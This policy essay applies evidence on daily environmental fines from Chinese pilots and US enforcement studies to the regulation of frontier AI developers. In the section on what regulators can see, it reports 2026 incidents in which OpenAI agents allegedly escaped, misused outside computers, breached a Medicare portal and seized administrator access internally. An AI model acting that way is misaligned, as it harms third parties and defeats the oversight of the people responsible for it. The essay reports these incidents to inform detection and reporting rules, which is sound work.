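Across the simulated cases, the one-stage fine cut total emissions three to five times as much as the two-stage fine. The paper later gives a ratio of five to seven, but its figures for the 30-day case work out to about four. The one-stage fine also reduced output slightly more, though the loss was tiny under both rules.

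The difference in expected penalties explains the gap. Thirty days of fines come to 10.4% of a firm's sales. Under the one-stage rule, a firm that has never been inspected multiplies this by 4.75% and gets an expected penalty of about 0.5% of sales, compared with under 0.02% for a one-time fine. That is enough to persuade some firms to buy equipment, which costs about 1% of output on average. Under the two-stage rule, the same firm can wait until inspectors catch it, pay the small fine, and then decide whether to buy the equipment. About 82% of firms comply once they face a follow-up, but few face one at any given time.

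Several assumptions favour the one-stage rule. The model assumes that the regulator can prove 30 days of violation on a first visit and collect fines for all of them. The two-stage rule avoids the difficulty of doing this. The model also assumes that firms know their odds of inspection and that settlements don't reduce the fine. Simulated fines scale with sales, whereas the actual daily fines had fixed limits, so a firm with annual sales above roughly 29 million yuan could not have faced the simulated rate in either city.

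The calculation also covers only one round of inspections. In the model, a firm that buys equipment keeps it, so a two-stage fine should add compliant firms each time inspectors reach a new group. If each round catches 4.75% of the remaining firms, compliance under the two-stage fine would overtake the one-stage figure after about five rounds. The simulation therefore supports a narrower claim than the headline ratio suggests, which is that counting from the first day changes behaviour sooner. Counting after notice might catch up if inspections continue, but the harm in the meantime would have to be tolerable.

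### The 2015 law

China extended the two-stage fine to the whole country in its revised Environmental Protection Law, which took effect on January 1, 2015. Jones Day's *China Begins Enforcing Newly Amended Environmental Protection Law* explains that fines under the old law had averaged less than a tenth of what it cost to fix the pollution, so firms paid them instead of fixing it.

Article 59 of the new law allows a daily fine, at the amount of the original fine, when a firm has received an order to stop an illegal discharge and has not complied. The count starts the day after officials deliver the order and runs until the reinspection, which has to take place within 30 days. If the firm is still violating, the officials issue a second order and the process repeats, with no limit on the total. The rules that accompany the law apply the fine to four kinds of conduct:

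- discharging more than the legal limit
- evading supervision, for example by falsifying monitoring data
- discharging banned pollutants
- illegally dumping hazardous waste

A zipper maker in Suzhou was one of the first to pay. It owed 18,000 yuan a day for 12 days, or 216,000 yuan.

The list is narrower than "any violation", and every item on it is something a firm can stop doing. The rules do not cover a one-off accident such as a burst tank.

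Use of the fine grew quickly during 2015. Jones Day had counted 15 cases by early March. *New environment law shows its fangs* (Liu, 2015) gives the totals for the first half of the year, *Polluters feel heat from new law* (China Daily, 2016) gives them through November, and *Antipollution law gets a performance review* (Zheng, 2016) gives them for the full year.

| Period in 2015 | Daily fines | Total (yuan) | Other measures in the same period |
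|---|---|---|---|
| First two months | 15 cases | 7.23 million | 107 cases of detention |
| First six months | 292 cases | 236 million | 1,092 production cuts, 1,814 equipment seizures, 782 detentions, 740 criminal cases |
| First eleven months | 611 cases | 485 million | 2,511 orders to cut or suspend production, 1,478 criminal referrals |
| Full year | 715 companies | 569 million | |

Companies that paid daily fines in 2015 owed an average of about 800,000 yuan, or roughly $120,000, each. In a survey, at least 85% of the fined companies said they had stopped their excess emissions, and in some regions 95% did. Zheng also reports that complaints about 100 closely monitored companies fell from more than 2,600 in 2014 to 205 in 2015.

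The effect of the daily fine can't be separated from that of the other measures. In the first half of 2015, officials curbed production nearly four times as often as they imposed daily fines, and they were also detaining managers. A factory owner who expects up to 15 days in detention may not think much about the daily rate. The 85% figure also comes from fined companies' reports about themselves, so although it is consistent with the Chongqing figures, it adds little independent support.

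Daily fines were rare even then. By the end of November 2015 officials had punished 51,000 companies for excessive discharges, and the 611 daily-fine cases equalled about 1% of that number. Some of the other companies must have fixed the problem in time to avoid a daily fine, but later work suggests that officials were often avoiding the tool. Chang and Zhang (2018), in *The Daily Penalty System Relating to China's Environmental Protection Law in 2017*, found that cases and fines had grown considerably. They also found that Article 59 was too vague about procedure, proof and amounts, and that it fitted badly with China's general law on penalties. Wu and Chen (2024), in *Daily Penalty System in Environmental Law of China*, found that officials had applied the fine very rarely over nearly nine years. They blamed a cumbersome rule and officers who did not dare to impose such heavy penalties.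 They proposed simpler conditions, a wider scope, and clearer guidance on when an officer may decline to impose the fine.

*Eliminating the myth of individual penalties in environmental law* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible reason for this reluctance. It describes "punishment deals", in which a polluter accepts one fine and keeps polluting, while the local government records a punishment and looks no further. The daily fine should break these deals, but officials have little reason to return, because a second fine for the same offence means more work for them and, in the view of Jiang and colleagues, adds nothing to their record.

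In their data for 30 provinces from 2009 to 2021, industrial dust fell by about a third and sulphur dioxide by about a fifth after the revision, but provinces with more penalties per company did not have significantly lower emissions. The study counts all environmental penalties, so it does not show whether daily fines in particular worked. Its estimate of the drop after 2015 also does not separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed nationwide in those years.

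*Environment penalty cases on the decline* (Hou, 2024) reports environment ministry figures that have a similar problem. Officials handled more than 190,000 cases under the law's special powers and related criminal provisions between 2015 and late 2024, but that total does not separate daily fines from seizures, production curbs and detentions. Penalty cases of all kinds fell by 66% between 2017 and 2023. The ministry credits better compliance, but softer enforcement would produce the same decline.

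China merged the 2015 Environmental Protection Law into an Ecological and Environmental Code, which took effect on August 15, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's landmark Ecological and Environmental Code takes effect* (2026). The Code replaced that law and nine other statutes, according to a 2026 bulletin from Fujian province's finance department. A drafter who wants to borrow the Chinese wording should therefore work from the Code, not Article 59 of the old law.

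### What carries over to AI developers

The firmest finding from China is that a fine which starts after notice can end violations that inspectors have found. There is almost no evidence that it prevents violations, since firms that inspectors had not yet fined carried on as before. How much this matters depends on what happens during the violation. If a developer publishes its safety framework two months late, the public loses two months of information but still gets the document, so a two-stage fine might be adequate. If a developer releases a model without a required test for dangerous abilities, the harm can come in the first week, before fines begin under a rule that gives the developer a warning and 30 days to comply.

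China's main reason for choosing the two-stage rule is also weaker for AI. Chinese inspectors had far more factories than they could visit, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could check all of them often. If it did, the start date would matter less, because the period without fines before the first inspection would be short. It would still matter for a violation that benefits the developer on the day of release.

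The start date should probably depend on the duty. The count can run from the first day of a violation if the deadline is public or the developer would have to know what it is doing, as when it offers a model that it has not tested. For vague duties, such as having a good enough framework, it is fairer to start when the regulator gives notice. For an order to suspend a model, the count can start on the date in the order. The regulator could also fine the days before notice at a lower rate than the days after it.

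The pilots also suggest that firms may move work to avoid the fines. In the Chinese simulation, relocation hardly changed overall compliance, but only because few firms could relocate, with just 313 of the 3,883 having an affiliate outside the area. Frontier developers can move work much more easily. A company that rents computing power in several countries can move a training run or a risky test without building anything. It can also hand the test to a partner, put the model in the name of a subsidiary that falls below the law's revenue threshold, or keep the model for internal use if the duty applies only to public releases.

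A drafter can close some of these routes by attaching the duty to whoever controls the model and by treating a company and its affiliates as one, as SB 53 already does when it measures a developer's revenue. The law can also cover any model offered to customers in the jurisdiction, wherever the company trained it, because few developers would give up a large market to avoid a testing rule. Internal use abroad would remain a gap, since the developer has no customers to lose and a regulator may have no right to inspect. A national law would at least stop developers from avoiding the rule by moving between states.

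Large Chinese firms kept growing while they cleaned up, which is somewhat encouraging because frontier developers are also large. However, the Chinese firms could clean up by buying treatment equipment and switching it on. A frontier developer can publish a report or admit an auditor just as readily, but it may not know how to make a model reliably refuse to help with a cyberattack. If a rule requires that before the developer knows how to do it, the only quick way to stop the daily fine is to withdraw the model.

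## Finding violations and making the threat believable

In the Chinese pilots, firms that inspectors had not yet fined went on polluting as before. In US research on water pollution, by contrast, fining one plant seems to have reduced pollution at neighbouring plants too. This is probably because the US regulator could see more of what firms were doing, and an AI regulator would see very little.

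### What a fine on one mill did to the others

US permits cap the organic waste and suspended solids that paper mills discharge into rivers. Large mills must measure their own discharges and report them every month. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, used these reports to follow 217 mills under 23 state and federal authorities. Between 1988 and 1996 the authorities inspected each mill about once a year, recorded 423 violations and imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

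After an authority fined one mill, the chance of a violation across all the mills it regulated fell by about 64% over the next year and by about 27% in the year after that. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the rest. Just over 2% of mills broke a limit in an average month, so the first-year drop was a little over one percentage point. Formal warnings and orders that cost the mill no money had no detectable effect, and an additional fine reduced violations far more than an additional inspection.

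The size of the fine mattered much less than whether there was one. A 1% larger fine was associated with 0.11% fewer violations, so doubling a fine would cut violations by only about 7%. Some of this comes from the equation, which uses the logarithm of the fine and so gives most of the weight to the step from no fine to any fine. Even so, $48,000 can't have changed the finances of many large mills, and it more likely changed their opinion of the regulator.

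Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, then looked at how much mills discharged instead of whether they broke the limit. They followed 251 mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004, when there were 39 fines with a median of $9,000. In the year after a fine, discharges across the state fell by about 7%. Most of the drop came from mills that were already within their limits. The average mill discharged less than 40% of what its permit allowed.

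These mills had a reason to cut their discharges further. Treatment ponds depend on bacteria, temperature and weather, so a mill that normally stays far below its limit can still exceed it by accident. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills whose typical discharge was under half the limit. When a fine seems more likely, a wider safety margin is worth paying for. A frontier developer can't fully predict its models' behavior either, so it might widen its margins for the same reason. But unlike a mill, which can't rewrite its permit, a developer writes its own safety framework and could get the extra margin by promising less.

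The monthly reports probably explain why US mills reacted to a neighbour's fine and Chinese firms did not. The US regulator already knew about nearly every violation, so the mills' main doubt was whether it would act, and a fine on a neighbouring mill removed that doubt. In the model that Hu and colleagues fitted to Chinese data, a firm had about a 5% chance of an inspection, and a fine on another firm did not raise that chance much.

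### How much of the change the fines caused

Regulators inspect mills with worse records more often, which can make it look as if inspections cause pollution. Shimshack and Ward corrected for this by controlling for each mill's average record and by using the inspection rate at other mills to predict inspections. They had no similar correction for the timing of fines, which isn't random either. A state agency may fine a mill while also cracking down in other ways, such as having a new director phone every mill manager, and the estimated effect of the fine would then include the effect of the whole crackdown. In the second paper, Shimshack and Ward reassigned the fines at random among mills in the same month, and the effect disappeared. That makes a national trend an unlikely explanation, but a crackdown in one state could still produce the result. Both papers cover 1990 to 1996, so the second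 does not independently confirm the first.

Mills reported their own discharges, and a neighbour's fine gives a mill a motive to under-report. Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference in reported discharges between months with an inspector on site and other months, even in the year after a fine. An employee who falsifies a report can also go to prison, whereas the company pays the ordinary fine for excess discharges.

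Mills that respond to a neighbour's fine may also be reacting to the much larger sums they could be made to spend on pollution controls. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012) gives EPA's figures for fiscal year 2011, when companies paid $168 million in fines but had to spend about $19 billion on pollution controls because of enforcement.

The wider literature mostly agrees that enforcement works. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) found consistent evidence that it reduces later violations at the targeted firm and elsewhere, and also cuts emissions. *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Shimshack, 2014) still called the subject understudied and controversial. *Environmental enforcement and compliance* (Alm and Shimshack, 2014) concluded that deterrence is important but cannot fully explain polluters'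 behavior.

Violations remained common among major US facilities, 57% of which exceeded a water permit at least once in 2005, according to a count cited in Glicksman and Earnhart (2008), *Effectiveness of Government Interventions at Inducing Better Environmental Performance*. Glicksman and Earnhart also expected larger chemical plants to respond more strongly to enforcement, but only one of their eight results agreed. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, later found that government-owned facilities mostly responded more strongly than private ones, which is a small reason for caution about how strongly private AI companies would respond.

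### Whether the chance or the size of a fine matters more

Under the deterrence condition, doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect as doubling its size. In Becker's theory, this holds only for a company that is neutral about risk. A company that dislikes risk reacts more to the size of the fine, while one that enjoys risk reacts more to the chance. Crime statistics suggest that the chance matters more, but laboratory experiments with students suggest that the size does.

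Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, gave environmental managers at US chemical plants hypothetical choices and found that they responded equally to the chance of a fine and its size. Being fined also made the managers more willing to comply afterwards, even if the chance and size of the next fine stayed the same. None of their plants had paid a fine in the previous two years, so the managers were guessing how they would behave.

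Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, studied actual discharges from 406 large chemical plants between 1996 and 2001. They measured the likelihood of punishment by the number of federal sanctions and its severity by the average cost of a sanction. Each was associated with lower discharges only when the other was high enough. With both at the highest levels in the data, a 10% rise in the number of sanctions on other plants in the state was associated with about 1.3% lower discharges, compared with 0.6% for a 10% rise in their average cost. When sanctions were very small, a 10% rise in their number was associated with about 1.8% higher discharges. They suggest that petty fines annoy managers who would otherwise comply out of a sense of duty, or that managers relax once the regulator has punished somebody else.

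There is some reason to doubt the backfiring result. Two other versions of the analysis, which measured the chance of punishment by inspections, found no effect of either kind. Sanctions were also so rare that most plants had none in a given year, and each zero had to be replaced with a tiny number to take logarithms. The estimates for weak enforcement depend heavily on that choice. The finding that the chance of punishment and its size reinforce each other is easier to believe. A fine of $10 million a day does little if developers think nobody will find the violation, and frequent inspections do little if the fine is trivial.

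### What a regulator can see inside a developer

A regulator can query a released frontier model, but it depends on the developer for information about almost everything that happens before release. Developers train, test and use unreleased models on servers that outsiders cannot inspect. A mill, by contrast, has a discharge pipe that an inspector can sample, a permit with a numeric limit and a report due every month.

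OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show how difficult it can be to detect unsafe conduct. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from the victim. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its complaint that for weeks beforehand the company had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. In June an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Attorney General's complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI itself, an incident that no outside victim could have reported.

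By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026), but it has admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state. The two counts may use different definitions. Outsiders cannot reconcile them because, according to the state, OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

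The FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $1 million for each day a report is late, but its 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer knows enough to believe that an incident occurred. Had the act been in force, OpenAI could have reported the July attack within three days of hearing from Hugging Face and owed nothing for lateness, however long its agents had been loose.

Other starting points give very different totals. The table's figures for the July attack are based on the assumptions that OpenAI heard about the attack on the fifth day after it began, reported it on the eighth, and had missed the first signs two weeks before it. For the Medicare breach, the gap between June and September is 63 to 121 days, depending on the exact dates.

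| The 72 hours start when | Late days, July attack | Late days, Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer learns of the incident | 0 | 28, if it learned in mid-August and reported in mid-September |
| The incident begins | 5 | 60 to 118 |
| The developer should have noticed | 19 | Depends on what its logs showed |

If daily fines start when the developer learns of an incident, companies have a reason to monitor less, because they would then learn of incidents later. Starting the fines when the incident begins is harsh on a company that could not have known about it. Starting them on the date a competent developer would have noticed the incident is fairer, but the parties may argue at length over that date. A statute can shorten the argument by setting a minimum standard, such as requiring staff to review the logs of any dangerous test within a day.

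A prompt report would not necessarily have helped Australia either, since reports under the bill go to US officials. A drafter who wants victims to know needs to add a separate duty to notify them, with its own daily fines.

### Ways to find more violations

Incident reports cover only what a developer knows and is willing to admit, so a regulator reading them can't distinguish a developer that hid an incident from one that had none. The water rules avoid this problem by requiring large mills to report every month, so a regulator notices a missing report and a false one is a lie on the record. An AI law could similarly require a named officer to sign a monthly statement of losses of control and dangerous tests, even when there is nothing to report. The regulator could easily fine a developer for each day a statement was late.

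Independent auditors can find lasting problems, such as a badly isolated test environment or a framework that staff ignore. An auditor who comes once a year will probably miss an attack that lasts two and a half days unless the logs recorded it. Under the FRONTIER Act the developer hires the auditor, who may not want to lose a client. The bill's apparent lettering error over record-keeping could also weaken audits, because an auditor without records has little to check.

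Whistleblowers can reveal what a developer has hidden, including the date it found out, which is needed to count late days. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks. A law could also pay whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does with 10% to 30% of what it collects in larger cases. At $1 million a day, 10% of a 100-day fine would be $10 million, perhaps enough to make up for a lost career in a small industry. But employees cannot report what nobody inside has noticed, which by OpenAI's account was the situation in July.

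Direct access lets a regulator read logs and examine internal models without relying on the company's account of them. It is the best way to find violations in models that only the company's staff use. The regulator needs experts who can interpret this material, but there are so few developers that it could assign a team to each.

Rivals are another source of information about violations. *Persuasion in the Political Marketplace* (Barber, Giustiziero and Weschle, 2026) examines EPA fines at more than 8,000 facilities over 12 years. Where competitors lobbied the EPA more, it was more likely to fine facilities that handled a lot of toxic chemicals and less likely to fine those that handled little. The paper interprets this as a sign that companies pass on tips about their rivals' most dangerous violations. The evidence is indirect, because the study observed lobbying, not tips. AI developers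 have strong motives to report each other, and they hire each other's staff. But they rarely see each other's internal tests, and a developer that takes the same safety shortcuts may prefer to keep quiet.

### Keeping self-reporting worthwhile

If a regulator wants developers to report their own violations, it has to forgive more of the daily fine when others are less likely to find out. Suppose a developer discovers that it broke a rule for 100 days, quietly fixes the problem and must decide whether to report it. At $1 million a day, reporting costs $100 million, less whatever the regulator forgives. The expected cost of staying silent is $100 million multiplied by the chance that someone finds out. If that chance is 10%, reporting is cheaper only if the regulator forgives more than 90% of the fine. If it is 50%, forgiving a little over half is enough.

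The daily amount cancels out of this comparison, so a larger fine does not make reporting cheaper than hiding, and it increases what a developer can expect to save by hiding. With a 10% chance of discovery and no forgiveness, a developer saves an expected $90 million by staying silent at $1 million a day and $900 million at $10 million a day. An extra penalty for concealment helps. If hiding a violation tripled the fine, the regulator would have to forgive only a little over 70% of the ordinary fine to make reporting cheaper.

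For decades, EPA's Audit Policy has reduced penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. According to NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?*, a guide for metal finishers, a company must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. The company cannot have had the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years, and the policy does not cover violations that seriously harmed the environment.

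Studies disagree on whether enforcement leads companies to use the policy. Stafford (2007), in *Should you turn yourself in?*, found that hazardous waste facilities were more likely to disclose if the EPA inspected them often, which fits the arithmetic above. Facilities that disclosed were also less likely to be inspected afterwards. But *Corporate self policing and the environment*, which compared 551 companies that disclosed with 551 that regulators had caught, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. Companies tended to disclose reporting violations rather than serious emissions.

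Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes research by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short on facilities that committed to police themselves. On average, these facilities had fewer toxic accidents, and regulators checked them less. Only those with clean records had fewer accidents, so an AI regulator should be slow to relax its checks on a developer with a poor record.

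Copying EPA's exclusion of serious harm would also be a mistake, because it would remove the incentive to report in cases like the Hugging Face attack, where early warning is most useful. A drafter could instead forgive most of the daily fine for any prompt report and punish the harm through a separate one-time fine.

### Whether one fine would reach the other developers

Shimshack and Ward left out states with fewer than four large mills, partly so they could measure how one mill's fine affected others. The average authority in their sample still regulated only about nine mills, not far from the number of frontier developers. The small number of developers is therefore a weak reason, by itself, to doubt that fining one would influence the rest.

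The mills' violations were already on file, and only the risk of punishment changed. But if a regulator fines a developer because a victim happened to complain, other developers may learn mainly to avoid harming people who are likely to complain.

The effect on other mills also faded by more than half in the second year. A regulator with only a few companies to watch might go several years without a case, and developers could conclude that it had lost interest. Political changes can create the same impression. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* that federal environmental enforcement has declined seriously since the first Trump administration.

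Competition between developers could also weaken the effect. If a daily fine forces one developer to withdraw a model, its customers go to a few rivals, who then have more to gain from a quick release. A paper mill sells into a large market, so it gains little when a neighbouring mill slows down.

A fine on one developer is most likely to influence others when the violation is public, such as an overdue framework or a refused audit. Each developer then knows that the regulator can see its own breach, and the first fine is evidence that the regulator will act. A fine for skipping internal tests would probably have little effect on other developers until the regulator gets regular reports and can check them.

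## Setting the daily amount against what a violation is worth

Even if a regulator finds every violation, a fine won't deter a company that gains more than the fine by breaking the rule. EPA has measured that gain for four decades. Its method works well for a factory that puts off buying equipment, but it misses most of what a frontier developer would gain by releasing a model too early.

### How EPA prices a violation

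EPA's penalties should take back at least the violator's gain, plus an amount for the seriousness of the violation, as EPA (2005) explains in *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance*. Since 1984 the agency has estimated the gain with a computer model called BEN, short for "benefit". According to EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models*, it needs the dates of the violation and of compliance, the cost of complying, and the date on which the company will pay. Atkinson (2023), in *Profiting from Pollution*, works through the example of a plant that should have installed equipment in 2000 but did so in 2010, for $1 million. The calculation has four steps:

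1. **Cost of complying on time.** Plant construction prices rose by 41% over the decade, so the same equipment would have cost $708,192 in 2000.
2. **Cost of complying late.** To have $1 million ready in 2010, the company would have had to invest only $426,003 in 2000. BEN assumes that the money earns what an average company pays its lenders and shareholders, which works out to about 9% a year here.
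3. **The difference.** By waiting, the company gained $282,189 in 2000.
4. **Its value today.** Invested at the same rate until 2010, that gain grows to $662,270.

A company that invested the $708,192 in 2000 would have had about $1.66 million ten years later. It could then have bought the equipment for $1 million and kept the rest.

The gain depends heavily on the assumed rate of return. In this example, EPA's rule of thumb of 5% a year gives about $628,000, while 7% gives $967,000. Either gain is small per day. Recovering $662,270 over ten years would take a daily fine of about $181, a tiny fraction of what the Clean Air Act allows.

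BEN also counts costs that a company avoids permanently, such as the staff and energy to run the equipment. It adds the full amount saved and whatever the company could have earned on that money. All figures are after tax, because compliance spending lowers a company's tax bill.

If a frontier developer ran a required $20 million safety test 30 days late, its gain by BEN's logic would be a month's return on $20 million, or about $142,000. If it never ran the test, the gain would be about $20 million before tax. Neither figure includes profit from extra sales.

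### Gains that BEN leaves out

BEN compares only costs, because it assumes that a company's revenue would have been the same if it had obeyed the law. EPA calls any gain from higher revenue an "illegal competitive advantage". An example is the profit from selling a banned pesticide, since no spending on pollution control would have made those sales legal. NEWMOA (2022), an association of state environmental agencies, tells inspectors that BEN does not calculate wrongful profits.

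EPA asked the public whether it could build a second model for these gains, and the broad consensus was that it could not. The agency therefore assesses each case separately, without a formula. An AI regulator that copied this method would have the least guidance where a developer's gains are largest.

The best available advice came from a panel of economists, in the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage (ICA) Economic Benefit (EB) Advisory Panel* (2005). EPA had sorted the cases into four types, one of which was a company that starts operating before the government approves, much like a developer that releases a model before a required test. The panel thought the categories were unhelpful and said that EPA should simply ask how much the violation raised the company's profits.

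A company that starts early can keep earning extra profit after it has caught up on its paperwork. In the panel's example, a company opens six months too soon in a market where full sales take a year to build up, and its sales stay higher until the date when it would have reached full sales legally. The panel also listed loyal customers and experience that lowers later costs as sources of lasting profit. But it warned that trying to prove a permanent gain in market share would probably be too speculative to survive scrutiny.

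For AI developers, that warning excludes some of the most valuable gains, because a court would struggle to put a dollar figure on them. A developer that gets a better model first can use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. It may also raise money on better terms or hire researchers who want to work with the leader.

To get around part of the problem, the panel suggested looking at what the company expected to gain when it decided to break the rule, using the business plan that managers put before their board. A developer that launches early and sells little has still shown that it thought the launch was worth the risk. However, the panel's members could not agree on when a penalty should be based on expected gains instead of actual ones.

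A dairy in Pennsylvania shows how useful such a document can be. Dean Dairy exceeded its wastewater limits from 1989 to 1994. It gained nothing by delaying a treatment plant, because it was paying higher sewage fees in the meantime, so BEN's approach would have found no benefit. But the company could also have complied by producing less, and its controller had calculated that this would lose it a customer and $417,000 in yearly earnings. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *United States of America v. the Municipal Authority of Union Township* (1998), the trial judge multiplied that figure over the period of the violations to get about $2 million, then doubled it to deter and punish. The resulting penalty of $4,031,000 was only 9% of the maximum, and the appeals court upheld it.

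An AI law could make this approach much easier by requiring a developer under investigation to hand over its launch forecasts, including any estimate of what a delay would cost. Developers would learn to write less down, so drafters would also need to set a default daily amount in the statute for cases with no forecast.

### The fine as a share of revenue

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, or about $185 million a day. OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), or about $109 million a day. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported about $102 billion for the third quarter of 2025, mostly from advertising.

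The table compares these figures with the FRONTIER Act's two main daily maximums, $1 million and $10 million, and with the $20 million a day reported for the AI Kill Switch Act.

| Company | Revenue per day | $1 million fine | $10 million fine | $20 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | $185 million | 0.5% | 5% | 11% |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | $109 million | 0.9% | 9% | 18% |
| Alphabet, Q3 2025 | $1.1 billion | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

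A fixed daily fine is about ten times as large relative to revenue for OpenAI as for Alphabet. A drafter could avoid this by setting the fine as a percentage of daily revenue. At 5%, it would be about $9 million a day for Anthropic, $5 million for OpenAI and $56 million for Alphabet. The Alphabet figure is arguably too high, because AI models bring in only part of the company's income, but a fine based on AI revenue alone would invite Alphabet to argue that its models earn very little.

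Companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales that its cloud partners make, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some partner sales, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *OpenAI's third-quarter revenue reaches $10 billion for the first time* (2026). If a statute bases fines on revenue without defining it, a developer can lower its fine by changing its contracts.

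The choice of year matters even more for companies that grow this fast. The EU's 3% maximum uses turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and 3% of a year's revenue at that pace is $168 million. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, it is about $2 billion. A fine based on the latest quarter would stay in proportion to the company's current revenue.

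### What a 30-day head start is worth

A developer's gain from breaking a rule is only the revenue that the violation adds, because most of its customers would have paid anyway. Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size releases a new model 30 days early by skipping a required test, then finishes the test while customers are already using the model, so the violation lasts 30 days.

Anthropic's daily revenue rose by about $57 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is a rough ceiling for what one new model adds, since some of the growth came from older products and new customers who would have signed up anyway. In the low case below, the model accounts for a tenth of the growth and the developer keeps 15% of the extra revenue, which was Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter. In the high case, the model accounts for all of the growth and the developer keeps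 half of the extra revenue. The high case also assumes that the lead fades gradually over the two months after the violation, which adds as much as another 30 full days of extra sales.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue per day | $5.7 million | $57 million |
| Share kept as profit | 15% | 50% |
| Full days of extra sales | 30 | 60 |
| Total gain | $26 million | $1.7 billion |
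| Daily fine that matches the gain, if the developer always pays in full | $0.9 million | $57 million |
| Daily fine that matches the gain, at a 50% chance of detection and with half the fine surviving settlement | $3.4 million | $229 million |

The two cases differ by a factor of more than 60, and the true figure could be almost anywhere between them. A fine of $1 million a day would just about cover the low case if the developer were certain to pay all of it. In the high case, even $20 million a day would total $600 million, about a third of the gain. The settlement discount is a guess, and EPA's record suggests the real discount is often larger for the biggest violations.

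There is evidence for both cases. Anthropic has been buying expensive short-term computing power to serve its customers, and a developer that is short of computing power can't sell much more by launching sooner. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the two quarters. But customers seem to respond quickly to new models. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in a quarter, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links this to demand for its more recent models and its products for businesses. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply over the same months. OpenAI had also cut its prices, so the new models may not explain all of its growth.

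Neither case includes the research lead or easier fundraising. If a month's lead raised a $1.5 trillion company's value by only 1%, the gain would be $15 billion, nearly nine times the high case. Executives probably think about such gains, though this one would be hard to prove.

A single fixed amount is hard to defend, because $229 million a day would be absurd for a late report and $1 million a day does almost nothing to deter a valuable early release. A drafter could set a modest amount for paperwork violations and a much larger one for offering an untested model. The statute could also let a court impose a fine of a multiple of the proven gain when that is higher. As the EPA panel noted, US sentencing rules for companies already do something similar by basing the fine on the larger of the gain and the harm.

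### What race models add

Part of a developer's gain depends on its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model of teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI is safe. If it isn't, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

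The winner of a safe race gets a prize worth 1, and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. If none of the n teams knows anyone's skill, including its own, each picks a safety level of μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5, and half of races end in disaster. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and 80% of races end in disaster.

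When two teams know each other's skill exactly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% on average, because the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. This is a small warning for regulators, since a law requiring developers to publish their progress on their next models could speed up the race. Reports on safety and incidents need not reveal that progress.

The paper doesn't model fines, but they are easy to add. Suppose the winner pays a fine proportional to the precautions it skipped, up to half the value of the prize for skipping all of them. The table shows the results for two teams, A and B, and the same values of μ and e.

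| Situation | Safety level of A | Safety level of B | Chance that A wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Fine on both | 0.83 | 0.83 | 50% | 17% |
| Fine on A only | 0.78 | 0.67 | 40% | 28% |
| B ignores safety, no fine | 0.33 | 0 | 22% | 93% |
| B ignores safety, fine on A only | 0.56 | 0 | 10% | 95% |

When two teams, A and B, are racing, a fine that binds both works well because neither falls behind the other by slowing down. A fine on A alone also helps, as long as B responds to what A does. Once A is more careful, B can win while taking fewer risks, so B becomes more careful too, though it also wins more often.

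A one-sided fine backfires only when the other team is reckless whatever happens. In that case, the fined team becomes safer but less likely to win, and its lower chance of winning adds slightly more risk than its extra safety removes. So whether US fines would help depends partly on whether developers outside their reach would be reckless regardless. If those developers cut corners mainly because American companies are close behind or ahead of them, fines on American companies could make them more careful too.

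The size of the fine also matters in this model. A maximum fine of 1% of the prize on both teams lowers the chance of disaster only from 50% to 49%. Even if the prize were only as large as Anthropic's market value, 1% of it would be $15 billion, and a fine of $20 million a day would take 750 days to reach that amount.

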